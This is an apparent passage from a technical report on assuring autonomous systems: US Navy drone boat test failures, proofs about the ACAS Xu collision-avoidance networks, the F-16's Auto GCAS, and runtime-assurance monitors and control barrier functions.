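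A poor choice of *g* can mislead testers too. If the boat also fails once in 100,000 voyages in calm water, the true rate is about double. There is about a 90 per cent chance that none of the programme's 10,000 calm runs would end in failure, so the testers would probably report about half the true rate, with a small margin of error.

### Newer searches from car research

Recent work mostly improves how programs generate dangerous behaviour, and much of it concerns cars. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026) uses a diffusion model, a program trained to turn random noise into realistic examples, to steer a hostile car towards danger in a traffic simulator. The planning software under test controls another car and reacts to the hostile one, so dangerous encounters develop from their interaction rather than from a script. In *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*,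 Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026) train a program by trial and error to find manoeuvres that make a driving system break its requirements. They compare how quickly it and earlier methods find failures, and how varied those failures are, and suggest that it can be an effective testing tool.

Navies could use both ideas, since a hostile boat that reacts is a better test than one on a fixed course. But a diffusion model learns what is realistic from recorded examples. Car researchers have large records of ordinary traffic, while no navy is likely to have comparable records of drone boats under attack.

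### Three failed trials in 2025

The US Navy wants groups of boats that can operate without a person commanding each one. Ukraine's drone boats, by contrast, are mainly remote-controlled, Reuters reported in August 2025. They cost around $250,000 each, while an American autonomous boat can cost as much as a few million. One supplier, BlackSea Technologies, was building dozens of boats a month. Several companies competed to supply the control software, so one firm's boat might run another firm's software.

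The first of the three failures came in May. The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025), excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, reported that boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled while the Navy was trying to launch 30 of them. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* puts the number that idled at more than a dozen. The boats relied on Lattice, autonomy software from the American company Anduril. The drifting boats were a potential hazard to other vessels, and crews towed them in overnight, finishing at nine the next morning.

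In a follow-up report, four sailors complained of safety violations and accused Anduril's representatives of misguiding the military. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected and checked the software configuration immediately. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Anduril responded to the newspaper's reporting in a blog post, where it admitted, "We do fail … a lot".

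On 23 June a support boat was towing a BlackSea drone boat at Channel Islands Harbor in California when the drone suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and its captain went into the water. DefenseScoop reported that the Navy ended the test early and called the Coast Guard and the harbour patrol for help. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1561*, the drone had reportedly received "an inadvertent command".

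In July a drone boat stalled during another test off California. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a second drone boat hit the stalled boat's starboard side, flew over its deck and landed in the water beyond. Rival companies BlackSea and Saronic had each built one of the boats. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes a video in which the moving boat approached at high speed and hit a wave just before the collision.

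One person with direct knowledge told Reuters that a combination of software failures and human error caused both the June and July accidents. The problems included breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the separate autonomy software. The Navy, BlackSea and Saronic declined to comment, and the Pentagon did not answer questions about the causes. After the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which had bought technology for the tests, paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, a supplier of control software for some of the boats. The pause does not establish that L3Harris's software was at fault, and the company said it stood behind the safety of its product.

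The table separates the causes as far as the reporting allows. The last column is partly inference, because nobody has published the boats' internal records.

| Failure | In the software | By people | Between systems, or between people and systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| May: boats idle | The boats rejected their inputs | Sailors blamed the contractor's guidance | The configuration and the inputs apparently did not match |
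| June: support boat capsizes | Unspecified software failures | Someone may have sent a command by mistake | The boat obeyed a command to move while under tow |
| July: boats collide | A fault accompanied the stall | Unspecified human error | The second boat kept moving towards a boat that could not |

### Which failures a search could have produced

The July collision suits a scenario search best. Engineers could simulate two boats and vary when one stalls, where it lies, how high the waves are and whether the other boat receives a report of the stall. RAPT already varies the positions of obstacles, and a stalled boat is an obstacle that appears without warning. Adaptive stress testing could find the most likely sequence that ends in a collision. But the result would depend on how the simulator handled sensing. If it gave the second boat the exact position of everything nearby, as a bench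 test might have given Watchkeeper correct altimeter readings, the search could not find a collision caused by a sensor missing the stalled boat.

The capsizing in June needed only two conditions, a boat under tow and a command to move. If a boat can be moored, under tow, idling, waiting to launch or under way, and can receive six kinds of command, there are 30 combinations. Adding a normal, delayed or broken radio link makes 90. Engineers could try them all on a bench in a day, with the propeller disconnected, and check that the engine stayed off whenever it should. The aim is to find the dangerous combination and block it, so they would not need to know how often operators send commands by mistake. A simulation in which the operator always sends the right command would not include a command to move sent to a boat under tow.

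A search like the one at Keyport would probably have missed the failure in May. The Keyport search varied tides, obstacles and time limits, but the boats in May stopped because they rejected their inputs. A simulator that passes commands straight to the decision software skips the code that checks and rejects them. To reproduce the failure, testers would have needed the real message link and the exact configuration for the exercise. With those, a rehearsal with two or three boats might have been enough.

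The number of boats affected also suggests a shared cause, which Sparrow and colleagues would expect in machines with the same design. If each of 12 boats independently had a 1 in 100 chance of idling, all 12 would idle together once in 10²⁴ exercises. Testers who assume that boats fail independently will therefore badly underestimate the chance of losing the whole fleet at once.

Idling was presumably meant as a safe response to bad inputs, and it usually is safe for a boat alone in open water. But in May it left a group of boats adrift near other vessels, and in July the stalled boat lay in the path of another moving at speed. A search that scores each boat separately would record an idle boat as safe. For the simulator to count a stopped boat as a hazard, engineers would have to score the whole group, including the crewed boats nearby.

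## ACAS Xu: proving properties of a collision-avoidance network

Searches such as adaptive stress testing can find failures but cannot show that none remain. Formal verification can show this for part of a system by proving mathematically that a model or program has a stated property for every input in a stated set. The set can be infinite because the proof handles whole ranges of values at once.

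Engineers already use proof on conventional software. Farrell and colleagues describe how the makers of the debris-removal vehicle wrote their requirements in a restricted form of English with exact meanings, then checked them with Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover. Proving properties of learned software is harder because it has no readable rules. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) call neural network verification an open problem despite years of effort in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

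Much of that effort has gone into ACAS Xu, collision-avoidance logic for uncrewed aircraft. It advises an aircraft whether to turn away from a nearby aircraft, called the intruder. ACAS Xu became the standard test case for proving properties of learned controllers because a mistake could cause a collision, its networks are small, and its inputs are physical quantities such as distance and speed, so engineers can write down what it should do.

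### From a table to 45 networks

The designers of ACAS Xu treated an encounter between two aircraft as a series of decisions under uncertainty, and calculated in advance how good each action would be in each situation. They stored the results in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, too large for existing aircraft computers. Engineers then trained neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. According to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018), the networks performed as well as the table in simulation.

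The system has seven inputs: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The last two inputs select one of 45 networks, one for each combination of nine time values and five possible previous advisories. An earlier version used one large network, but the small ones are faster because the aircraft runs only one at a time.

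The selected network takes the other five inputs and gives a score to each of five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3 degrees per second. The advisory with the lowest score wins. Each network has 300 units in six layers of 50, so its weights and offsets number

(5 × 50 + 50) + 5 × (50 × 50 + 50) + (50 × 5 + 5) = 13,305.

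Engineers had tested the collision-avoidance logic in 1.5 million simulated encounters. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) considered this insufficient for the networks, because a network might go wrong between the tested points. A grid with only 100 values for each of the five inputs has 10 billion points, and each of the 45 networks would need its own grid.

### How Reluplex reaches a proof or a counterexample

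Each unit in these networks computes a weighted sum of its inputs, *z*, and outputs max(0, *z*), a function known as a ReLU. If *z* is positive, the unit is active and outputs *z*. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. Both cases are linear, so once the case of every unit is known, the whole network reduces to linear equations, which the standard simplex method can solve quickly. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

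Reluplex extends the simplex method so that it can usually avoid most of these combinations:

1. Engineers state a property as limits on inputs and outputs. For example, if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score.
2. They reverse the property, so that the program looks for an input within the limits that breaks it.
3. The program gives every quantity a trial value. Some values will lie outside their limits or contradict the ReLU rule, and the program repairs them one at a time.
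4. It also works out the range of each unit's sum. If the whole range is positive or negative, the unit can be in only one case.
5. If the program has repaired the same unit five times, it splits the problem into one branch where the unit is active and another where it is inactive.
6. It stops when it finds values that satisfy every condition, which are a counterexample, or when every branch ends in a contradiction, which is a proof.

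Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10 per cent of the units settled all the others, but this is not guaranteed. They proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that the time every known method needs in the worst case grows very rapidly with the size of the network.

### A network of two units

A network small enough to work by hand has one input *x*, two units and one output *y*:

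*h*₁ = max(0, *x*)

*h*₂ = max(0, −*x*)

*y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂

Suppose engineers want to prove that *y* is never above 1 when *x* is between −1 and 1. They look for an *x* in that range that makes *y* greater than 1. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, which shows only that *y* is at most 2. This bound doesn't settle the question, so they have to split on the first unit.

- If the first unit is active, *x* is at least 0 and *h*₁ = *x*. The second unit's sum is then zero or negative, so *h*₂ = 0. This gives *y* = *x*, which is at most 1.
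- If the first unit is inactive, *x* is at most 0 and *h*₁ = 0. The second unit then gives *h*₂ = −*x*, so *y* = −*x*, which is also at most 1.

Both branches contradict *y* > 1, so the property holds for all of the infinitely many values of *x* in the range. The two units have four combinations of cases, but one split was enough because the first unit's case determined the second's.

Now suppose the engineers claim that *y* stays below 0.5 when *x* is between 0 and 1. The program looks for a *y* of at least 0.5, starting with every value at zero. It raises *y* to 0.5, which requires raising *h*₁ to 0.5. But *h*₁ can be 0.5 only if the first unit's sum is 0.5, so the program sets *x* to 0.5. The second unit's sum becomes −0.5 and its output stays at 0. These values satisfy all the constraints, so *x* = 0.5 is a counterexample, and the program found it without any split.

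### The properties and the counterexample

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties on an early prototype of the 45 networks. The table shows seven of those properties, with the combined computing time for all the networks where the check produced an answer.

| Property | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | 41 proofs, 4 unfinished | 110 hours |
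| Similar conditions: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proof, 35 counterexamples | 23 hours |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each | All proofs | 11 hours |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proof | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Unfinished | No figure |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

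The other three properties each concerned one network, and the program proved all three. The slowest proof took 50 hours. All the reported times together come to about ten days.

The counterexample in the last row was an input for which the network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already revealed this kind of discrepancy, and the engineers planned to retrain the network. Reluplex therefore confirmed a known fault. Its main contribution was the proofs, which no number of simulations could have provided.

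The 35 counterexamples in the second row were harmless. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so an aircraft that is already turning may continue to turn even when the intruder is far away. Engineers judged this acceptable, so the fault was in the property rather than the networks. Watchkeeper's landing software had the opposite problem. It met a specification that was itself dangerous, so a prover would have verified it.

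### From one advisory to a whole encounter

Each of these properties concerns a single run of one network, but an aircraft avoids a collision through a series of turns. If the intruder is directly ahead and the network alternates between "weak left" and "weak right" each second, every advisory satisfies the property in the table's third row, because none is "clear of conflict". But the aircraft returns to its old heading every two seconds and keeps flying towards the intruder.

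A closed-loop study includes the aircraft's motion, so each advisory changes the situation in which the network issues the next. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from collisions. They counted a state as unsafe if the aircraft were within 500 feet (about 150 metres) of each other horizontally with no vertical separation. They divided these states into small groups and calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. They kept only the positions from which the network would have issued the advisory that led to the collision, then went back another second. A collision was possible if any path led back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet (18.5 kilometres), where the system starts working, and the system was safe if every path ended before then.

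To make the verification manageable, the researchers rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the network. A computer could then run the network on each grid value without analysing the network's units. When the rounded system allowed a collision, they made the grid finer until they found a collision that the original networks also allowed.

They found such collisions under assumptions that favoured the system. The sensors were perfect, the aircraft turned immediately and the intruder flew straight at a constant speed. Real intruders sometimes do fly straight, so a collision under these assumptions is strong evidence against the prototype, although a proof of safety under them would be weak evidence of safety in real flight. The result does not show that later versions have the same fault. With tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed, Bak and Tran could prove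 that the rounded system was safe.

That guarantee also has a gap, because Bak and Tran checked for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at the highest speeds in the study close at 2,400 feet per second, so they could cross the unsafe zone in less than half a second, between two checks. Bak and Tran say that known techniques could extend the analysis to continuous time.

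Assuming an immediate turn also leaves out any handoff to a person. If a remote pilot has to carry out the advisory and takes five seconds, aircraft closing at that speed will be 12,000 feet closer together, a fifth of the distance at which the system starts working. A proof that includes the pilot would need an upper limit on the delay, and the experiments on drivers give averages but no such limit.

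Engineers can sometimes avoid tracing whole encounters by proving that a vehicle never leaves a safe region. Let *S* be the region and *f*(*x*) the state one step after *x*, with the controller and the vehicle's motion both included. If

*x* ∈ *S* implies *f*(*x*) ∈ *S*,

then a vehicle that starts in *S* stays there, however many steps it takes. The 2026 competition included 12 problems of this kind, and the best tools settled all of them, with six proofs and six counterexamples. The systems had between two and six state variables. A truck on a muddy track has many more, and its engineers would first need equations for the mud.

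### Rounding errors and faulty provers

Most proofs assume exact numbers, but computers round them. Imagine a computer that keeps four significant digits, and a property that a score must stay below 1,000.9. The exact score is

1,000 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1,000.8,

so the property holds. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it rounds the total to 1,001 and breaks the limit. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1,000 both times. Real computers keep far more digits, but a network performs thousands of such additions, and different processors may perform them in different orders.

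Ladner and colleagues warn that an input extremely close to a property's limit may count as a violation on one computer and not on another. The competition's earlier rules allowed a small tolerance, so in principle one tool could prove a property, another could produce a counterexample, and both could count as correct. The 2026 rules require an exact violation before a counterexample can overturn another tool's proof. Engineers can guard against these discrepancies by proving a stricter limit than they need, with a margin larger than any possible rounding error.

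The prover also has to round numbers. Reluplex checked its accumulated error after every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that these checks increase confidence in the results but don't guarantee them. PyRAT, a French tool that came third in 2026, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

Provers can also contain ordinary bugs. In the main part of the 2026 competition, the organisers counted 94 incorrect results from the fourth-placed tool and one from the winner. The count includes answers that merely lacked a valid counterexample. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none. Its makers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant.

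The competition has no independent way to check most proofs. On one set of 200 image problems, the tool ACT reported 200 proofs, while the overall winner reported 123. Nobody produced a counterexample, so ACT received full credit. But the people who set the problems had removed most of the cases with known counterexamples, and they warn that the set may not expose false proofs. The organisers hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof that another program can check. An army that relied on a proof for safety would have good reason to require a checkable proof too.

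### What the tools can handle in 2026

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported eight teams and 25 sets of problems. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 sets. Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu cases within the limit of 116 seconds per case, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. The winner, α,β-CROWN, needed about two seconds for many of them, whereas Reluplex had averaged more than two and a half hours per network on its first property. Better hardware accounts for part of the difference.

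The table gives the winner's results on networks of different sizes. For all the problems except ACAS Xu, the task is to determine whether small changes to an image can change the network's answer.

| Network | Parameters | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
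| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGGNet-16 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The largest network, VGGNet-16, has about 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, yet the winner settled every problem on it. The winner did worse on the vision transformers, which are about 2,000 times smaller than VGGNet-16 but use more complicated arithmetic. Size alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a proof is feasible, because feasibility also depends on the kind of network and how much the property allows the input to vary. Some of the VGGNet-16 problems let only one pixel vary.

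Researchers are still extending the original method. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) presents a verification framework for convolutional networks, the kind many cameras use to recognise objects.

### Properties that nobody can write down

For the supply truck's cameras, stating the property to be proved is a more basic difficulty than the size of the network. For ACAS Xu, "the intruder is directly ahead" translates into a range of angles. No known set of limits on pixel values separates hostile vehicles from the rest, and even a colour image of 52 by 52 pixels has 8,112 such values. Hostility also depends on who is driving and what they intend. A farmer and a militia may use the same model of pickup, so two identical images can require different answers, and any formula based on the image alone must get one of them wrong.

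Researchers partly avoid this problem by proving robustness. They take a photograph that a person has already labelled and prove that the network's answer stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount δ:

if |*x*′ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ δ for every pixel *i*, then *x*′ gets the same label as *x*.

This needs no definition of a hostile vehicle, but it covers only small changes to each photograph, and the proofs quickly become difficult. Ladner and colleagues include a network, specially trained to make proofs easier, that correctly labels 57 per cent of a standard set of small photographs. When each pixel may change by up to about 3 per cent of its full range, the winning tool can prove the correct answer for only 35 per cent of them. An enemy can use a camouflage net or a layer of mud, either of which would change many pixels by far more than that.

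The objection therefore defeats any claim to have proved that a machine recognises its targets, but proof may still be useful for the rest of the machine. In *IDDMBSE*, Baras, Damera and colleagues (2026) propose sorting requirements at the start into those that engineers can check by analysis and those that need experiments. They demonstrate the method on an autonomous ground robot, with some funding from the US Army Research Laboratory. Because formal models quickly lose accuracy, they combine proof with simulation and with monitors that run during operation.

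Several requirements from the earlier accidents belong in the first group. Engineers could try to prove that a drone boat never starts its engine while its status is "under tow", or that Watchkeeper never lowers its nose after a supposed landing unless GPS height also puts it near the runway. These properties concern a few variables in conventional code, and violating either could destroy a vehicle or kill someone. Engineers can also prove that a small monitor is correct instead of proving the whole system.

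Proof can reduce the amount of testing too. Suppose five of the truck's 20 factors affect only its braking logic, and engineers prove that logic correct for every combination of those five. Testers then have 15 factors left, with

4¹⁵ ≈ 1.07 billion

cases instead of 1.1 trillion. At a million simulated runs a day, that takes about three years instead of 3,000. The saving depends on the five factors having no effect elsewhere. Speed, for instance, affects braking distance but also blurs the camera image, so testers would still have to vary it when they test the detector.

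Proofs about decision logic are also limited to how the system responds to what its sensors report. Engineers might prove that the truck always brakes when its detector reports a person within a certain distance, but that proof would still hold if the detector missed a kneeling soldier and the truck drove into him.

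## Automatic ground collision avoidance on the F-16

Since 2014 the US Air Force has fitted F-16 fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), software that takes control from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It rolls the aircraft upright, pulls it out of the dive and returns control to the pilot. Auto GCAS is the best-known working example of runtime assurance, in which a simple monitor can switch a system to a safe backup. The F-16's monitor checks the pilot's flying, and engineers want to use the same kind of monitor to check learned software.

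Auto GCAS is meant to prevent "controlled flight into terrain", in which a disoriented, distracted or unconscious pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Such crashes account for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) from DVIDS, the US military's media service.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a May 2016 flight over Arizona in which a student pilot fainted while turning at nearly 9 g. In less than ten seconds, his F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 (about 5,200 to 2,400 metres). A cockpit voice warned him of his altitude, and his instructor ordered him three times by radio to recover. Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

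### From terrain map to pull-up

The system works in six steps:

1. The aircraft carries a digital map of terrain heights. Engineers shrank the map files by a factor of 2,000 to 8,000, according to Plane & Pilot's *Future Flight*.
2. The computer locates the aircraft on the map and predicts the path it would follow if a recovery began now. It repeats this prediction continuously.
3. It compares that path with the terrain ahead, raised by a safety buffer.
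4. As long as the path clears the buffer, the computer does nothing. When the two meet, it takes control.
5. It rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, which means that the wings produce lift of five times the aircraft's weight.
6. It returns control as soon as it calculates that the aircraft will clear the terrain.

The computer predicts the aircraft's recovery path rather than its current path, so a pilot can dive straight at a target without triggering the system, as long as there is still room to pull out.

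The pilot can interrupt the manoeuvre at any time. Otherwise the computer keeps control until the aircraft is clear of the ground, which stops control from switching back and forth near the trigger point. In two cases over Nevada, the system took over at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground. The Air Force Safety Center told Popular Science that both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped with the recovery. The system would also return control to a pilot who was still unconscious, and might then have to save the aircraft again.

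### Why the system does not wait for the pilot

Suppose a jet is flying at 250 metres per second in a 30-degree dive. It is losing height at 250 × sin 30° = 125 metres per second. If the roll and the lag in the controls take 1.5 seconds, it loses about 190 metres before its nose starts to rise. In the pull-up, its path bends upwards at a rate of *g*(*n* − cos γ)/*V*, where *V* is the speed, γ the dive angle and *n* the lift as a multiple of the weight. Adding up the height lost until the aircraft is level gives

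(*V*²/*g*) ln[(*n* − cos γ)/(*n* − 1)] = (250²/9.81) ln(4.134/4) ≈ 210 metres.

The whole recovery therefore takes about 400 metres and has to start about 3.2 seconds before the jet would hit the ground. A warning at that height would come too late, because it would leave the pilot no time to react. Allowing 3 seconds for the pilot to react, close to the average that drivers needed in takeover experiments, adds another 375 metres.

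| Dive angle | Height for automatic recovery | Extra height for a 3-second reaction | Height at which a warning must sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 39 m | 65 m | 104 m |
| 15° | 151 m | 194 m | 345 m |
| 30° | 397 m | 375 m | 772 m |
| 60° | 1,075 m | 650 m | 1,725 m |

A pilot following the hills at 100 metres would set off this warning with every 5-degree descent, but the automatic system would not act until the jet had descended to 39 metres plus the system's buffer.

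Hobbs and colleagues report a 1995 study of how early a recovery can start before pilots find it a nuisance. Pilots flew toward the ground at various speeds and angles and started an aggressive recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers used these choices to set the limit, and count a recovery as nuisance-free if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could still succeed. A warning 3 seconds before that moment would come while many alert pilots were still flying the dive as planned.

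### Why preventing the crash comes third

The designers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering with the pilot second, and preventing collisions third. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (Swihart, Barfield and colleagues, 2011) explains why avoiding a nuisance warning ranks above recovering the aircraft.

"Do no harm" requires that the system not start a recovery during aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly to complete one, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. "Do not interfere" requires that the system not intervene during landings and that the pilot be able to choose the level of protection or switch the system off. Pilots have a "norm" setting and, for low flying, a "min" setting that shrinks the safety buffers and so protects them less.

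The order makes sense because pilots can turn the system off. In one study of the system's development, a pilot said that a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn it off. Suppose the present system prevents 98 per cent of these crashes, and a more sensitive version would prevent 99.5 per cent but lead one pilot in ten to switch it off. The sensitive version would prevent only about 90 per cent of the crashes (0.9 × 99.5).

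### Tests and results

In autumn 1998 a team from the US Air Force, Lockheed Martin, NASA and the Swedish air force made 29 test flights in a modified F-16, performing more than 350 manoeuvres, such as dives at the ground and mountainsides. They also looked for cases where the system interfered with normal missions. A second programme began flight tests in 2009 under NASA's lead, according to *NASA Pioneers Ground Collision Avoidance System*.

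The air force began installing the system in September 2014. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the system had saved two pilots within four months, the first during a steep strafing attack. *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (Teichmann, 2026) reports that the air force is still expanding and upgrading it.

Counts of the aircraft and pilots saved differ slightly. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop the system, credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, gives 12 F-16s and 13 pilots in *Auto GCAS*. AFRL does not date its figure, so it may be older. EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* also reports three F-22s saved.

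Neither AFRL nor Lockheed Martin reports the number of failures alongside its count of saves. AFRL states that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these crashes, but there are too few saves to confirm that figure. Even with 12 saves and no failures, the true failure rate could be as high as 22 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, because 0.78¹² ≈ 0.05. The 98 per cent figure presumably comes from test flights and analysis of earlier crashes.

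### The Simplex architecture

This arrangement is an example of the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) credits to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha. A Simplex system has an unverified main controller that performs well, a verified backup controller, and a decision module that switches to the backup when the system nears the edge of its safe envelope. On the F-16, the pilot is the main controller, the roll and pull-up is the backup, and the decision module compares the predicted path with the terrain.

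This approach is attractive because engineers verify only the small parts, not the large main controller. Hobbs and colleagues note that the proof gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when they change that controller. This matters for learned software, which developers may retrain every few weeks.

The first thing to prove is that the backup keeps the system safe from every state in which the switch can occur. Let *A* be the set of allowed states, such as "above the ground", and *S* the set of states in which the monitor may still switch. Write φ(*t*, *x*) for the state that the system reaches after the backup has controlled it for *t* seconds from state *x*. Engineers have to prove that

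*x* ∈ *S* implies φ(*t*, *x*) ∈ *A* for every *t* ≥ 0.

A jet 50 metres up in a 30-degree dive is in *A*, because it has not hit anything, but it is not in *S*, because no pull-up can save it. Since no computer can simulate the backup for ever, engineers usually show that the backup brings the vehicle to a state it can hold indefinitely, such as level flight or a standstill, without leaving *A*. The F-16's designers made this easier by giving the system only one recovery manoeuvre, which they could check beforehand and which pilots already knew from training.

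Engineers also have to prove that the monitor detects the limit in time. Suppose the spare height can shrink by up to 125 metres per second, the monitor checks it every tenth of a second, and the switch takes up to another tenth. The monitor then has to act while at least 25 metres remain. This calculation has to use the longest possible delay. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a monitor for a vehicle that had to stay within a metre of its intended line. The monitor took 0.028 milliseconds on average but 4.13 in the worst case observed, about 150 times as long. That was still well within the vehicle's 50-millisecond control cycle, but the test may not have produced the longest possible delay.

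Designers can reduce the delay by calculating the safe region *S* in advance, but a region that has to be safe in all circumstances will be small, so the monitor will intervene often. Calculating *S* during operation allows a larger region but requires a faster computer. The F-16 calculates *S* in flight because it depends on the terrain below.

Both proofs assume that the sensors and the map are right, and that the monitor's code does what its designers meant. Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation*, checked the second assumption for Copilot, a language that NASA uses to write monitors for experimental vehicles. Their tool proves that the compiled monitor behaves the same as the one the engineer wrote. While building it, they found several bugs in Copilot's compiler, including code that could corrupt memory and a function that returned 1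 instead of 0 for an input of 0. Even correct code can enforce the wrong limit, so engineers have to validate a monitor as well as verify it.

### Control barrier functions

A switch that waits for the last moment produces an abrupt manoeuvre. A control barrier function limits the main controller gradually instead. Let *h*(*x*) measure the safety margin in state *x*, with zero as the edge of the safe region. A filter lets a command *u* through only if

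d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*,

where d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which the margin would change under *u*, and α is a positive constant. When the margin is large, it may shrink quickly. When it reaches zero, it may not shrink at all. If the main controller asks for a command that breaks the condition, the filter substitutes the nearest one that meets it.

Hobbs and colleagues illustrate this with a car driving towards a wall, and the supply truck can take the car's place. The truck is *d* metres from an obstacle, moves at speed *v* and can brake at up to *b* metres per second squared. Its margin is the distance left over after an emergency stop:

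*h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*b*).

If the truck accelerates at *u*, the margin changes at a rate of −*v* − *vu*/*b*. Putting this into the condition and rearranging gives

*u* ≤ *b*(α*h*/*v* − 1).

With *v* = 10, *b* = 5 and α = 0.5, the limits are as follows.

| Distance to obstacle | Margin | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 40 m | 5 m/s² |
| 30 m | 20 m | 0 (hold speed) |
| 20 m | 10 m | −2.5 m/s² |
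| 10 m | 0 | −5 m/s² (full braking) |

A Simplex switch would not intervene until 10 metres, when it would brake the truck as hard as possible. The filter starts to slow the truck at 30 metres. With a larger α, the filter would start braking later and more sharply.

The guarantee holds only if every safe state has an available command that satisfies the condition. Full braking always satisfies it here, because it leaves the margin unchanged. But the proof uses the value of *b* that engineers put into it. If mud cuts the real braking from 5 to 3, the truck needs almost 17 metres to stop from that speed. When a person steps out 10 metres ahead, the filter will calculate that the truck can just stop, but the truck will hit them at about 6 metres per second.

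Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, flew a filter based on this theory on a modified F-16 in September 2024. They believe it was the first such test on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft. The computer continuously predicted a backup manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees, and calculated the margin *h* that it would leave. It then mixed the pilot's command with the backup's:

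command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, with λ = e^(−β*h*).

Here β is a positive constant and *h* is at least zero. The value of λ rises from almost zero far from a limit, where the pilot has full control, to 1 at the limit, where the backup has full control. In 14 test scenarios, the pilot tried to break limits on altitude, g-force and position, sometimes several at once.

Singletary and colleagues report complete success, and the aircraft stayed within its altitude and position limits. The measured g-force exceeded its limits by fractions of a g because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than those in the model. The model also treated the aircraft as a single point and ignored wind. When the pilot kept pushing towards the altitude floor, the aircraft bobbed gently up and down as control shifted between him and the filter. The filter also began to act relatively far above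 the floor. The researchers could have reduced the bobbing by giving the pilot less control near the limit, but chose not to.

Mixing the pilot's commands with the filter's also changes the handoff. With Auto GCAS, the pilot either has control or does not, and the display shows when a recovery starts and ends. With a blended filter, the pilot and the filter share control, so testers would need to find out whether pilots can tell how much control they have.

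### Whether the main controller still needs verification

If a verified monitor's proofs hold and their assumptions are met, no command from the main controller can push the system past the limits that the monitor enforces. Supporters of runtime assurance sometimes suggest that the main controller therefore need not be verified, but Hobbs and colleagues say that runtime assurance is not a substitute for some confidence in the main controller's safety.

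One reason is that the backup will sometimes fail in practice, so the accident rate still depends on how often the main controller needs it:

accidents per hour = calls on the backup per hour × chance that the backup fails when called.

Suppose the truck's monitor and brakes fail once in every 1,000 times they are needed. To meet the target of one failure in 100,000 hours, the learned driver can need them at most once in 100 hours. If it needs them every 10 hours, the truck will fail ten times as often as the target allows. If the backup worked 98 per cent of the time, as AFRL claims for Auto GCAS, the learned driver could need it only once in 2,000 hours. Testers therefore still have to measure how often the learned driver needs the backup. Showing that it does so less than once in 100 hours takes about 300 hours without an intervention, while proving the whole target directly would take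 about 300,000 hours without a failure.

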